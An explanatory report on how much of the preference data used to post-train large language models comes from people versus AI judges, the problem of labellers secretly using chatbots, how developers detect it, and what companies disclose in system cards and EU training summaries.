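These figures don't show a steady rise in AI labels. AI produced most of the labels for Constitutional AI in 2022. For Llama 2 in 2023, Meta assembled about 2.9 million comparisons, including public datasets, and only about 1% came from a dataset described as synthetic. Meta also had evidence that human labels were worth paying for. In Meta's helpfulness tests, GPT-4 chose the same response as the company's labellers 58.6% of the time, compared with 63.2% for Meta's reward model, although the reward model had the advantage of training on similar comparisons.

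NVIDIA's figure of over 98% for Nemotron-4 340B is the AI-generated share of all data used for supervised and preference fine-tuning, not just of labels. That data includes about 800,000 programming examples, more than all the other sets combined. NVIDIA counted about 20,000 human-annotated items, half of them example answers and half preference data. It also mixed in public datasets, some of which people had annotated, so the human contribution was larger than 20,000 items.

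The largest preference set had 300,000 examples, or 30 for every item of human preference data. A reward model trained on the human items ranked most of these examples by predicting what NVIDIA's labellers would have preferred. A dataset can therefore be almost entirely synthetic and still depend heavily on a much smaller set of human judgments. Any mistakes those labellers shared could spread to many more pairs.

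NVIDIA first used an ordinary AI judge, showing it each pair of responses in both orders and keeping only the consistent verdicts. It switched to the reward model because, on the difficult chat comparisons in a standard test, the reward model was right 87% of the time and the judge 54%. The gap is weak evidence about AI judges in general, since Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 81% on the same category. But the switch meant that the automatic share could stay high while the labels came to depend more on human preferences.

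In Meta's breakdown of Llama 3's multilingual example answers, the human share depends heavily on what counts as human. Linguists and native speakers supplied 2.4% of the examples directly. Another 18.8% were model responses to prompts from human annotators, where a reward model helped choose among several attempts, so people supplied at least the prompt in 21.2% of cases. Existing datasets, such as exam questions, provided 44.2%, and the remaining 34.6% were translations of synthetic reasoning problems.

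Meta used synthetic data most where human work was slow or scarce. Meta found it impractical to have people read very long documents and write questions about them, so earlier versions of Llama 3 wrote most of that material. Meta also wanted more programming examples than it could get from annotators with the right expertise. Neither reason applies to comparing two short replies, which may be why Meta continued to collect human preferences for Llama 3.

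A falling human share doesn't necessarily mean fewer human labels. NVIDIA had about 10,000 items of human preference data for Nemotron-4 340B. For Nemotron 3 Nano and Super, it used HelpSteer3, whose preference dataset alone is four times as large. It also trained both models on votes from visitors to LMArena, so part of the increase came from unpaid volunteers. For Super, it added "more recently collected human preference data". NVIDIA doesn't state who judged the new preference data for Nemotron 3.5 Super, so it is unclear whether the increase continued.

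Google is less specific. For Gemma 3, it used reward models "trained with human feedback data", along with rewards from running code and checking maths answers. It describes a similar approach for Gemma 4, with an added thinking mode in which the model reasons in writing before it answers, but mentions neither human nor AI labels in its section on post-training. NVIDIA's *Gemma 4 31B IT* (2026), a page for customers who run Google's model through NVIDIA, lists the training labelling as "Undisclosed". Human labels probably still played a part in Gemma 4, since the approach was similar, but these documents don't show how large a part.

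### The evidence on closed models

Cost and published methods are two reasons to think the AI share is growing in closed models. AI labels are much cheaper than human ones, and AI judges have improved greatly since the main comparisons of 2023. Anthropic still lists Constitutional AI among its methods. Lambert writes that many teams new to RLHF avoid collecting human data and use AI feedback or ready-made reward models instead, and he expects AI feedback to be used for more of the process over time. But new teams are a poor guide to the largest companies, because vendors of human data give priority to customers with big budgets and well-known brands.

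Open recipes are also an imperfect guide because their developers can get better answers from other companies' models, which a company that already has the strongest model can't do. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA used the Chinese model GLM-5 to generate several candidate responses to each chat prompt, then picked the best with its own reward model. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B generated 3.5 million programming solutions, and DeepSeek's models generated 3.7 million maths solutions.

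Meta ran into this problem with Llama 3. Its two smaller models improved when they trained on examples from a larger one, but the largest model gained nothing from its own output and sometimes got worse. Meta then had the model write programs and tests, ran them, and gave it any errors to fix. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first but passed after the model revised them. The helpful information came from running the code rather than from asking the same model for another opinion. These were example answers rather than preference labels, but the result suggests that leading companies can't simply replace people with their own models' unaided judgment.

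The move to automatically checked rewards is better documented, and it reduces the role of both human and AI preferences. When NVIDIA distilled its specialist models into Nemotron 3.5 Super, the chat specialist supplied the training signal for about 27% of roughly 56,000 prompts, based on the published prompt shares and batch sizes. Specialists in reasoning, vision and tasks such as programming and web search supplied it for 64%, and a copy of the model from before each round supplied it for the rest.

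Answers described as "automatically checked" are sometimes judged by an AI model. The reasoning specialist trained on 90% science, 5% maths and 5% programming problems. Software tested the programs, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash, another AI model, checked the science and maths answers, giving about 311,000 verdicts over 80 updates of 4,096 responses each. Checking an answer is a narrower task than deciding which of two replies people would like, and whether it counts towards the AI share depends on the definition. The growth since Llama 2 looks dramatic if these verdicts are included, but there is much less published evidence of growth if only preference labels count.

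However, Mercor's rapid growth shows that companies still spend heavily on human work. OpenAI and Anthropic both still use human ratings, and Lambert writes that professional workforces currently produce the datasets for the most popular models.

But a developer can spend heavily on people and still get only a tiny share of its labels from them. Lambert puts a smaller six-week contract for preference data at about $500,000. At the earlier estimate of $14 to $17 for a pair judged by three generalists, that would buy roughly 29,000 to 36,000 pairs. The same amount would buy 8.3 million AI labels at the 2023 price of $0.06 each. A developer that spent equally on both would have human judgments on about 0.4% of its pairs.

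Lambert concludes that the exact balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. As of 2026, no open model has come with all its human preference data and an account of how the developer collected it. One reason may be that vendors' standard contracts often forbid buyers from releasing what they make with the data. The evidence supports the view that AI has a large and probably growing role in training closed models, but it isn't enough to put a percentage on that role.

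### Is human work shrinking or moving?

Some of the human effort has moved from judging responses to choosing what models train on. According to Lambert, human data besides preferences is now used mainly for prompts and for tasks at the limit of what models can do. For Llama 3, Meta listed mathematical skills in which the model was weak and asked people for problems that would teach those skills. The model wrote the step-by-step solutions. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, data vendors helped NVIDIA prepare research questions that take 50 to 100 web searches to answer, and two Chinese models, MiniMax 2.5 and GLM 5.1, carried out the searches.

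Some evidence suggests that prompts from people are harder than AI-written ones. When NVIDIA prepared the data for Nemotron-4 340B, it had the same model answer both AI-written prompts and requests from real chatbot users. Its reward model rated the answers to the AI-written prompts as more helpful on average, and NVIDIA concluded that those prompts were simpler. NVIDIA did this in 2024 and used Mixtral, a much weaker model than today's, to write the prompts. Current models may write harder ones, especially if a developer keeps only the prompts that its assistant fails.

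*What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* measures what expert-built tasks can add to a model that has already finished training. The researchers trained Super on five of Surge AI's datasets, one at a time, to see the effect of each. The software engineering tasks raised its score on SWE-bench Pro V2, a programming test, from 86.9% to 92.1%. The tasks on using office tools taught it to look for information before acting. On a test of workplace automation, the share of tasks in which it never opened the inbox or the messaging app Slack fell from 74.3% to 41.2%.

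These are substantial gains for a strong model, and they didn't require anyone to compare two responses. But they are measured against the same model before the extra training, so they don't show whether AI-written tasks of similar difficulty would have worked as well. A developer would need to know that to decide whether to keep paying experts.

Evaluation still depends heavily on people too, and its results can end up in training. Google reports Gemma 4's ranking on LMArena, and NVIDIA trained its Nemotron 3 reward models partly on earlier votes from the same site. Votes cast to rank models may therefore help train later ones, and a company that counted only paid labellers would leave those votes out.

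The total amount of human work is harder to establish. xAI dismissed hundreds of generalists while Mercor's business grew, which fits a shift from simple comparisons towards specialist tasks and rubrics. But spending on human work can rise while the hours worked fall. If a developer doubled its budget but replaced labellers at $20 an hour with specialists at $150, it would buy 73% fewer hours. Neither developers nor vendors publish the figures that would show whether total hours are falling.

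## What goes wrong when labellers use AI tools to do the judging?

When a labeller secretly asks a chatbot which response is better, the developer pays for an AI label and stores it as a human one. The developer has fewer human judgments than it thinks, and it can no longer trust its measurements of how often people agree with each other or with AI judges. Vendors forbid this practice and have dismissed people for it. Nobody seems to have measured how common it is in preference work; the published figures come from writing tasks and research surveys.

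### Secret use and recorded help

When a developer supplies the AI help itself, for example by showing labellers a model's critique of each response, it knows which model wrote the critique and who read it. It can also collect some labels without the critique to measure its effect. The developer can't know or measure any of this when a labeller opens ChatGPT in another window.

Vendors differ in how much AI use they allow. Mercor's *LLM Usage Policy* lets contractors use a language model to correct grammar and adjust phrasing, but not to assess responses or write the reasons for a choice. Outlier tells contributors not to use any outside tools unless an administrator requires them.

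Misuse of AI tools can also develop gradually. HuffPost Greece's *«Αιμομιξία» στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, which relays interviews by New Scientist, describes a worker called Carol who was terrified of losing her income and first used AI to check whether her work followed the guidelines. After that, she found it easier to put everything through a language model.

### Two experiments with summaries

*Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) reports the best-known estimate, from a small experiment in June 2023. The researchers paid 44 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to condense medical abstracts into about 100 words, at $1 per summary, or an estimated $15 an hour. They chose this task partly because it is laborious for people and easy for a chatbot, so AI use was probably more common than on most tasks.

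To detect AI use, they trained a classifier to distinguish summaries people wrote for an older study from summaries ChatGPT wrote. It correctly classified 99% of test examples, or 97% when its training data didn't include the abstracts either. Of the 46 new summaries, it gave 21 (46%) at least a 50% chance of being AI-written and 15 (33%) at least a 98% chance, hence the widely quoted range of 33% to 46%. Because the sample was so small, the uncertainty is wider than that range, and the two confidence intervals together run from 20% to 61%.

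The researchers also recorded keystrokes, which gave them a separate check on the classifier. Five workers typed their whole summary, and the classifier labelled all five summaries as human-written. The other 41 summaries involved some pasting, but many workers had only pasted phrases from the abstract. Among 13 summaries that shared little text with the abstract, the classifier labelled 10 as AI-written, so the workers who submitted those 10 had probably pasted a chatbot's output.

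In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues repeated the task on Prolific, a platform that recruits people for research. About a third of the 168 workers who received no instructions about AI used it. The researchers then assigned 720 workers to nine conditions, which combined three ways of asking for the summary with three levels of difficulty in using a chatbot. The table shows the estimated share of workers who used AI.

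| Instruction | No obstacle | Abstract shown as an image | Copying and pasting disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Indirect request, such as "in your own words" | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Direct request not to use AI | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

A direct request combined with either obstacle cut AI use by more than 40%, while the indirect request had no clear effect by itself. Asking workers afterwards whether they had used AI was of little use, since only 11 of the 31 who had finished implausibly fast or pasted in traces of ChatGPT's web page admitted it.

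Neither experiment measured preference comparisons, so their figures could be too high or too low for that work. Choosing between two responses takes one click, so a chatbot saves no writing unless the labeller also has to justify the choice. But it saves reading and fact-checking, which are most of the work when the responses are long. Contractors on a continuing project have more to lose than someone earning $1 for one summary.

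### Estimates from 1% to 80%

More recent results vary widely because the studies cover different platforms and tasks. In surveys with 250 participants, *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) found AI use in fewer than 10% of responses on Prolific but more than 80% on Mechanical Turk.

Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, observed AI use directly instead of inferring it from the text. They obtained the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly, and matched them by time to 712,930 submissions those workers made between December 2022 and February 2026. An AI model then checked whether ChatGPT had supplied or materially contributed to an answer. Over two-thirds of the workers had used it this way at least once, but it had contributed to only 1% of submissions, and the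 rate had not detectably risen in three years.

The details are more worrying for anyone who buys comparisons. About half of the affected submissions included choices, ratings or other short fixed answers, and 55% included a subjective answer such as an attitude or preference. So some people ask a chatbot for opinions that researchers wanted from the people themselves. AI use was also more common on longer and better-paid tasks, and labelling projects are often both.

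The 1% figure may be too low because Sehgal and colleagues could not see use of other chatbots, which about three-quarters of the workers also used more than once a month. It may also be too high for Prolific workers in general, because the study covered only regular ChatGPT users, who may rely on AI more than others do. The workers' submissions came from more than 127,000 different studies, whereas a contractor may do similar comparisons for weeks and so have more reason to look for a shortcut.

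The 21 heaviest AI users, about 5% of the group, made 64% of the affected submissions, and leaving them out reduced the overall rate from 1% to 0.4%. This concentration matters for preference data because a small group can produce most of the comparisons. In a workforce like Anthropic's early one, where about 20 people made roughly 80% of them, one of those 20 could put AI labels on about 4% of the dataset.

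### Reports from preference projects

The most direct evidence about preference work comes from journalists. For *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects. These projects can involve more than 10,000 people and include rating ChatGPT's responses to real users. Two contractors knew of people who had lost their jobs for using AI. One said it happened "all the time", and another admitted using AI and shared what appeared to be a termination letter. Mercor, which had hired two of the three contractors, told Cox that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so.

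The problem also affected earlier projects for Google, according to internal Scale AI documents that Inc. obtained. Landymore recounts in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* that "spam" flooded one programme between March 2023 and April 2024. The spam included gibberish, false information and "GPT-generated thought processes". Former contractors said many of the people responsible still got paid. Scale called the story inaccurate and said it had safeguards to remove spam before anything reached customers.

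These accounts show that some labellers on projects for leading developers use AI without disclosing it, and that vendors take this seriously, but not how common it is. Counting dismissals would miss labellers who weren't caught and might include some who did nothing wrong. The Scale documents also seem to be more about written work than about choosing between responses.

### What the developer loses

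The simplest loss is money. Suppose a developer spends $500,000 on comparisons, three generalists judge each pair, and 40% of the labels secretly come from a chatbot. At the contractor rates estimated earlier, the developer has paid $200,000 for 35,000 to 43,000 AI labels. It could have generated them itself for $2,100 to $2,600 at 2023 prices.

AI labels that labellers produce secretly are probably also worse than the ones the developer would have generated itself. A developer can choose the AI judge, test its instructions, show it the responses in both orders and record the probabilities it assigns. A labeller in a hurry is likely to ask one chatbot once and submit only its choice, which may depend on which response came first.

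Labellers' mistakes also stop being independent when they use the same chatbot. If two of the three people judging a pair rely on it, they will usually outvote the third, and the majority label will repeat any mistake the chatbot made. Rules for cleaning data can make this worse. For example, NVIDIA keeps the three judgments that agree most, which would tend to retain the chatbot's choices and discard those of people who disagreed with it.

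A model may also end up grading its own answers, as when a labeller uses ChatGPT to help rate ChatGPT's responses. AI judges tend to favour answers from their own model family, and the developer can't correct for this bias if it believes a person made the choice.

Using AI tools to judge conversations can also compromise users' privacy. OpenAI's contractors read real prompts that may contain personal information, and a contractor who pastes one into another company's chatbot gives it to a business the user never dealt with.

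Secret AI labels distort the human evidence developers use to find out what is wrong with their models. This is a more serious problem than "model collapse", the deterioration of models trained repeatedly on AI-generated text, which reports of undisclosed AI use often warn about. Collapse seems less likely. Mark Lee of the University of Birmingham, quoted by HuffPost Greece, calls it the worst case and thinks that even 10% human data would prevent it. The successful experiments with openly AI-labelled data also suggest that models can learn from AI judgments without deteriorating.

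### How secret AI use can raise agreement

Developers often treat a high agreement rate as a sign of good data, but undisclosed AI use can raise it. Suppose two people agree on 70% of comparisons, two runs of a chatbot agree on 95%, and a person and the chatbot agree on 68%. If labellers secretly delegate 40% of their labels at random, two labels on the same pair are both human 36% of the time, one of each kind 48% of the time and both from the chatbot 16% of the time. The measured agreement rate is

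$$0.36 \times 0.70 + 0.48 \times 0.68 + 0.16 \times 0.95 = 0.73$$

Agreement has risen from 70% to 73%, so the data look slightly better, although people made only 60% of the labels.

The effect is larger when the developer uses the same labels to test an AI judge. The model that the labellers secretly consulted agrees with people 68% of the time. If that model is the judge, its measured agreement is $0.6 \times 0.68 + 0.4 \times 0.95$, or 79%, because 40% of the supposedly human labels came from another run of the same model, and two runs agree 95% of the time. The table shows both calculations for other amounts of delegation.

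| Labels secretly delegated | Labels people made | Measured agreement between labellers | Measured agreement between the AI judge and labellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 70% | 68% |
| 20% | 80% | 70% | 73% |
| 40% | 60% | 73% | 79% |
| 60% | 40% | 78% | 84% |

At 20%, the agreement rate between labellers has barely changed, so it gives no warning. Yet the AI judge now appears to agree with people more often than they agree with each other, and a developer could reasonably conclude that it is ready to replace them. In fact, the judge agrees with people 68% of the time, and people agree with each other 70% of the time.

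The numbers in the example are invented, but AI judges do tend to agree with each other more than people do. In *TaP*, AI judges agreed over 90% of the time, and people nearly 80%. The example also assumes that all labellers use the same chatbot. If they used several that often disagreed, agreement would rise less.

Undisclosed AI use also weakens methods that correct AI labels with a small human sample. In the earlier example, the AI judge picked the longer response 70% of the time and people 55%. If labellers secretly used the same judge for 40% of the human sample, the sample's figure would rise to 61%. The correction would then remove only 9 of the 15 percentage points of bias, and the assistant would learn the remaining 6 as if they reflected human preferences.

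### Why a click leaves little to detect

A preference label may be only an A or a B, which gives a text detector no writing style to analyse. Prolific's AI detector checks only open-ended answers, according to Sehgal and colleagues, so it would miss AI-assisted submissions that included choices or other short answers, which were roughly half of all AI-assisted submissions.

Written reasons give reviewers more to examine, but they don't show whether the labeller made the choice. One labeller can make the choice and have a chatbot write the explanation, while another can have the chatbot choose and then explain its answer in their own words. Reviewers are likely to suspect only the first, even though that labeller did the judging.

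General-purpose text detectors are also unreliable. Veselovsky and colleagues found that GPTZero recognised only 6 of 10 summaries they had made with ChatGPT, so they built their own classifier. They could do this because they had similar summaries from before ChatGPT existed, which a new labelling project rarely has. Detectors have changed since 2023, but an internal document from the OpenAI projects still bans them as unreliable. Managers on Scale's Google project, however, advised supervisors to use a detector called ZeroGPT.

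OpenAI's contractors instead look for repeated words, AI-style punctuation and very fast work. The document tells reviewers to judge the overall pattern and not to explain their suspicions to labellers, who would then learn what to hide. Some labellers already know what to hide. A worker called Alice told New Scientist that only careless people get caught, since anyone can ask a chatbot to avoid the usual signs.

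Test items work poorly for preference data. As *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) explains, there is usually no true label to test against, and a good chatbot will pass the items that do have a clear answer. To detect chatbot use, the developer needs pairs that people judge correctly and common models get wrong. These become harder to find as models improve.

### Comparing labellers with common models

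A developer can also give the same comparisons to popular AI models and look for labellers whose choices add nothing to the models' answers. Counting matches alone would be unfair, since an honest labeller will often agree with a model. To avoid this, Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, propose a score based on whether a labeller's choices help to predict those of other labellers once the model's answer is known.

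The method starts with comparisons on which the model gave the same answer, say A. It measures how often a labeller matches a colleague on the same comparison, then subtracts how often the labeller's answer on one comparison matches the colleague's answer on a different one. Using the figures from the example above, suppose people also choose A on 68% of these comparisons:

- Someone who copies the model always answers A. This matches an honest colleague 68% of the time on the same comparison and 68% of the time on a different one, so the score is 0.
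- An honest labeller matches an honest colleague 70% of the time on the same comparison. On different comparisons, they match only by chance, which happens $0.68^2 + 0.32^2$, or 56%, of the time. The score is 0.14.

The gap is small, and it shrinks as more people cheat. If 40% of the colleagues also copy the model, an honest labeller's score falls to 0.08. With the 20 to 30 judgments per person in HelpSteer3-Preference, chance could easily hide a gap that small. The method also needs several labels on each pair and a reference model similar to the one labellers use.

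Zhang and colleagues tested their assumptions on two datasets of subjective labels and five kinds of model, then added simulated cheats to the data. When groups mixed different kinds of cheating, their score was more robust than the alternatives they tried. It is designed to detect people who copy a model or answer at random on some of their tasks. It is less suited to detecting someone who forms an opinion and then changes it after consulting a chatbot, and it would give a score of 0 to an honest person whose taste happened to match the model's exactly.

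### Monitoring, accusations and privacy

Vendors therefore rely heavily on watching people work. Mercor's *Account Security and Conduct* describes software that takes a few screenshots an hour while a contractor's timer is running. Mercor can reduce or reverse pay for work done with prohibited tools, and since July 2026 it has blocked connections that hide a user's location. Screenshots catch some people. Bob, another of New Scientist's interviewees, had secretly used AI before he was promoted to a job that involved catching others. He found ChatGPT open in browser tabs and desktop folders whose names revealed that their owners were using AI. But a screenshot won't show a chatbot on a contractor's phone.

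Monitoring also collects a lot of private information. Mercor says that its software doesn't access personal files as long as contractors keep them closed while the timer is running, so contractors are responsible for any message or medical letter that appears on screen. The vendor then has to keep the images of their screens safe, and vendors' records are not always secure. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* reports that Business Insider found 85 Scale documents about clients' projects, some marked confidential, that anyone with the link could open.

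When AI use is rare, even an accurate check for it can produce mostly false accusations. Suppose a check flags 90% of AI-assisted submissions and 5% of honest ones. If 1% of 10,000 submissions are AI-assisted, it flags 90 of those and 495 honest ones, so 85% of the accusations are false. If 40% are AI-assisted, only 8% of the accusations are false. A vendor that doesn't know how common AI use is can't tell what share of its accusations are false.

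Some researchers already penalise workers on weak evidence. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected written answers online reported seeing some that AI had produced. The most common clue was an AI-like writing style. Of those 44, 39% had rejected submissions and 39% had blocked workers. People who write formally, or who learned English from textbooks, may be especially likely to be suspected.

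An appeal can correct some of these mistakes. In *AI Training & Integrity*, iMerit promises to review any extra information from people it removes for using a language model. However, reviewers on OpenAI's projects are instructed to keep the reasons for an accusation secret. This may keep the clues useful for longer, but it also makes false accusations harder to answer and correct.

Workers often go unpunished when their AI use isn't obvious. Sehgal and colleagues found that researchers approved payment for 99.6% of AI-assisted submissions, about the same share as for other work. Where the instructions clearly banned AI, researchers approved all 60 of the AI-assisted submissions they had decided on. Sehgal and colleagues recommend judging workers on signs gathered across many studies, since a few people account for most of the AI use. This seems fairer than dismissing someone over one odd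 sentence, although a vendor would have to keep longer records on every worker.

### Would better pay and more time help?

Pay and time limits affect how tempting it is to use a chatbot. Ed Stackhouse, who assessed answers from Google's Bard chatbot for Appen, said that raters could get two minutes for an answer that would take 15 minutes to verify (Meyer, 2023, *A.I.'s exploitation of human workers could come back to bite it*). Such a rater can guess, work unpaid or ask a chatbot, and the developer can't tell from the label which happened. Alice also blames the terms of the work, and told New Scientist that companies wanting quality data should offer quality contracts.

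The evidence on how pay affects AI use is weak. About a third or more of workers used AI in the summary experiments, which paid roughly $15 an hour on Mechanical Turk and £9 on Prolific. On Prolific, Sehgal and colleagues found more AI use on better-paid tasks, even after accounting for how long the tasks took. Better-paid tasks may be harder, though, so this doesn't show that higher pay causes AI use. No experiment here gave some labellers more money or time for the same comparisons, so developers can't tell what effect either would have. Longer time limits still make sense, because nobody can do 15 minutes of checking in two minutes without help.

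### When AI help makes people better judges

Banning AI can make the work worse. In the Prolific experiments, AI-written summaries kept 40% of the abstract's essential keywords, compared with 31% for human-written ones. Among workers who seemed to have written their own summaries, those directly asked not to use AI kept fewer keywords than the others. Xu and Malkin found that measures against AI use reduced it without necessarily improving the data.

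Labellers who don't use a chatbot may also produce worse labels than the chatbot would. One contractor told Cox of paying no attention and choosing at random, or deliberately picking the worse response to sabotage the model. A random choice between two responses agrees with another person's choice half the time, whereas the chatbot in the example above agreed 68% of the time. If a ban led labellers who now rely on a chatbot to choose at random instead, the labels would come from people but be less informative.

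The best argument for AI help is that a model can point out errors that people miss. In OpenAI's *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), people who read a model's critiques found flaws in summaries that they would otherwise have missed. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI trained a model to criticise code. The model caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but sometimes described bugs that didn't exist. People working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer invented ones.

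These experiments concern errors that someone can verify, so they support using AI to help judge correctness more than taste. A labeller can run a program to check an AI critic's report that it crashes on an empty list, but may simply adopt the critic's assessment that a reply is cold. Zhang and colleagues cite research in which people relied too heavily on AI suggestions, even wrong ones.

Developers can also collect human and AI judgments independently and then combine them. He, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4*, had 415 Mechanical Turk workers sort 3,177 pieces of text from scientific abstracts into categories such as background, method and finding. The best way of combining 20 workers' labels was 81.5% accurate, and GPT-4 was 83.6% accurate. Adding GPT-4's labels to the workers' raised accuracy to 87.5%, because the workers were better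 at recognising findings and GPT-4 was better at recognising the other categories.

The gain from combining the two sets of labels depended on people and GPT-4 making different mistakes, so it would have been very small if most of the workers had secretly copied GPT-4. He and colleagues collected their labels in August and September 2023, a few months after the first summary experiment on the same platform. Only two of the eight ways of combining the labels beat GPT-4 alone by a clear margin. The task also had correct answers, so the result doesn't show that the same mixture would work for preferences.

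A developer that wants both AI help and independent human judgments can ask labellers to choose first, then show them the AI's critique and let them change their minds. If it records both choices and the critique, it could still test AI judges against the first choices, and the changes would show which labellers correct real mistakes and which follow the critic every time. This takes longer than asking for a single choice, and it works only if labellers don't consult a chatbot before making their first choice.

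## What do AI companies disclose about the mix?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google disclose that they train on both human work and AI-generated data. Their main public documents don't give the proportion of human to AI labels and rarely distinguish between who wrote the prompts, who wrote the responses and who judged them. EU and California law now require summaries of training data, but neither requires this breakdown.

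### System cards

A system card is the report a developer publishes with a new model, mostly about its abilities and safety tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, is more than 200 pages long and has two sentences about the people who judge responses. Anthropic writes that it finds workers through "data work platforms" for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing", and that it uses only platforms committed to fair pay and safe working conditions. The company doesn't name the platforms or say how many workers there were, what they were paid or how many comparisons they made. The passage is about Anthropic's models in general, so it doesn't show how much of this work went into Fable 5.1.

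Anthropic has reworded its description of its training data since the Claude 4 card of 2025. The *Anthropic Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, quotes the earlier version, which listed "data provided by data-labeling services and paid contractors", data from users who had opted in, and data Anthropic generated internally. The description in the Fable 5.1 card omits contractors and instead lists public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and "synthetic data generated by other models". The wording has probably changed more than the practice, because the passage about crowd workers is almost unchanged, and "private datasets" could include the labels they produce. "Other models" could mean earlier versions of Claude or another company's models.

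The Claude 4 card referred readers to Anthropic's Inbound Services Agreement, a contract on its website that requires crowd-work vendors to meet minimum standards for workers' wellbeing. The Fable 5.1 card mentions only "our procurement contracts", without a link, which makes the workers' conditions harder to check. The blogger Zvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found no meaningful differences in the training section of the next card, from November 2026.

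OpenAI used the same sentence about its data for several models in a row, including in *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, and *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). The sentence lists public information, information from partners, and information that "our users or human trainers and researchers provide or generate". The last category could cover a user's question, a contractor's choice between two answers or a researcher's example, so readers can't tell who judged the answers.

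OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shortens this to "diverse datasets" and no longer mentions human trainers. OpenAI credits some of Astra's better behaviour to changes in "our grading during reinforcement learning", but doesn't say in its description of the training whether people or models do the grading. OpenAI may still use human trainers, since its EU summary for the same model, dated one day earlier, includes data from vendors.

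Google is more direct about preferences. Its answers about Gemini 2.5 in Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* list "human preference and tool-use data" among its post-training data and "reinforcement learning from human and critic feedback" among its safety measures. The critic is probably an AI model, in which case Google is acknowledging both human and AI labels, but it doesn't say how much of each it uses.

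### The EU's training summary

The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of the content used for training. The summary is meant to help people enforce their rights, especially over copyright and personal data (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*). The Act therefore calls for it to be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed". The European Commission's AI Office published a six-page form for the summary in July 2025. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. Providers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for older models.

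OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) shows what the form reveals in practice.

| Part of the form | What OpenAI disclosed |
|---|---|
| 1.1 and 1.2 Provider and model | OpenAI Ireland. The model isn't a fine-tuned version of an earlier one and reached the EU market on 3 September 2026 |
| 1.3 Size | More than 10 trillion tokens of text, 1 billion images, and 1 million hours each of audio and video |
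| 2.1 Public datasets | Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, and others it describes but doesn't name |
| 2.2 Private datasets | Content from partners, and unnamed datasets from other third parties |
| 2.3 Crawled data | Pages collected by GPTBot and filtered, covering about March 2013 to May 2026 |
| 2.4 User data | Interactions with products such as ChatGPT and Codex, subject to users' settings |
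| 2.5 Synthetic data | Output of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and unnamed internal and third-party models |
| 2.6 Other data | Data that OpenAI and its vendors created |
| 3 Processing | Respect for websites' opt-out signals, and filters for illegal content |

Part 2.5 gives the most specific information about AI's role. OpenAI names three of its own models and acknowledges using other companies' models for some of the synthetic data. It uses specialised models to produce examples for instruction following, reasoning, coding, safety and other purposes, particularly where training data is scarce. These examples could include preference labels, but OpenAI doesn't mention them.

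Part 2.6 covers human work in two sentences. OpenAI writes that it and its vendors create data for a wide variety of tasks, such as data representing real office work, which "experienced professionals" helped produce. This fits the move towards expert-built tasks and rubrics. OpenAI doesn't name any vendors or mention comparisons or ratings, although its contractors score ChatGPT's responses to real users.

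A comparison doesn't fit neatly into this form. Suppose a contractor judges two responses to a ChatGPT user's question. The question belongs in part 2.4, the responses arguably in 2.5 and the contractor's choice in 2.6. If an AI judge chooses instead, the choice also belongs in 2.5. OpenAI already reports data in all of these parts, so it could raise the AI share of its labels from 10% to 90% without changing any answer on the form.

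Exact dataset sizes wouldn't reveal the change either. If OpenAI trained on 1 million comparisons of 1,000 tokens each, they would total 1 billion tokens, less than 0.01% of the training text. Preference data can shape an assistant's behaviour while adding little to the size of its training data, so a useful disclosure has to count labels separately.

Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) covers the Gemini 3 Pro family, from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash. Unlike OpenAI, Google explicitly lists "human-preference data", along with instruction tuning data and reinforcement learning data. Google also reports that publicly available Gemini 3 models generated synthetic data, and that fine-tuned internal models and models too narrow to count as general-purpose may have done so too. Because the summary describes the family as a whole, readers can't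 tell which model generated data for which.

Google's description of its other data is vaguer than OpenAI's. It covers data that the company buys or produces as part of its business, and data that comes "directly from its workforce". "Workforce" might mean only Google's employees, or it might also include the contractors who rate Gemini's answers. Google has treated the raters at GlobalLogic as that firm's responsibility, so it may not count them as its workforce, in which case their labels would be among the data it buys.

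### How good are the summaries?

The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin grades these summaries in *GPAI Training Transparency*. By early December 2026, it had found 80 and graded 64. Blankvoort and colleagues, who developed the method, had found only five by 12 January, none from the major developers. The table shows some of the grades.

| Summary | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
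| Apertus, Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| Nemotron 3 and 3.5, NVIDIA | B | C+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro, Google | C+ | C |
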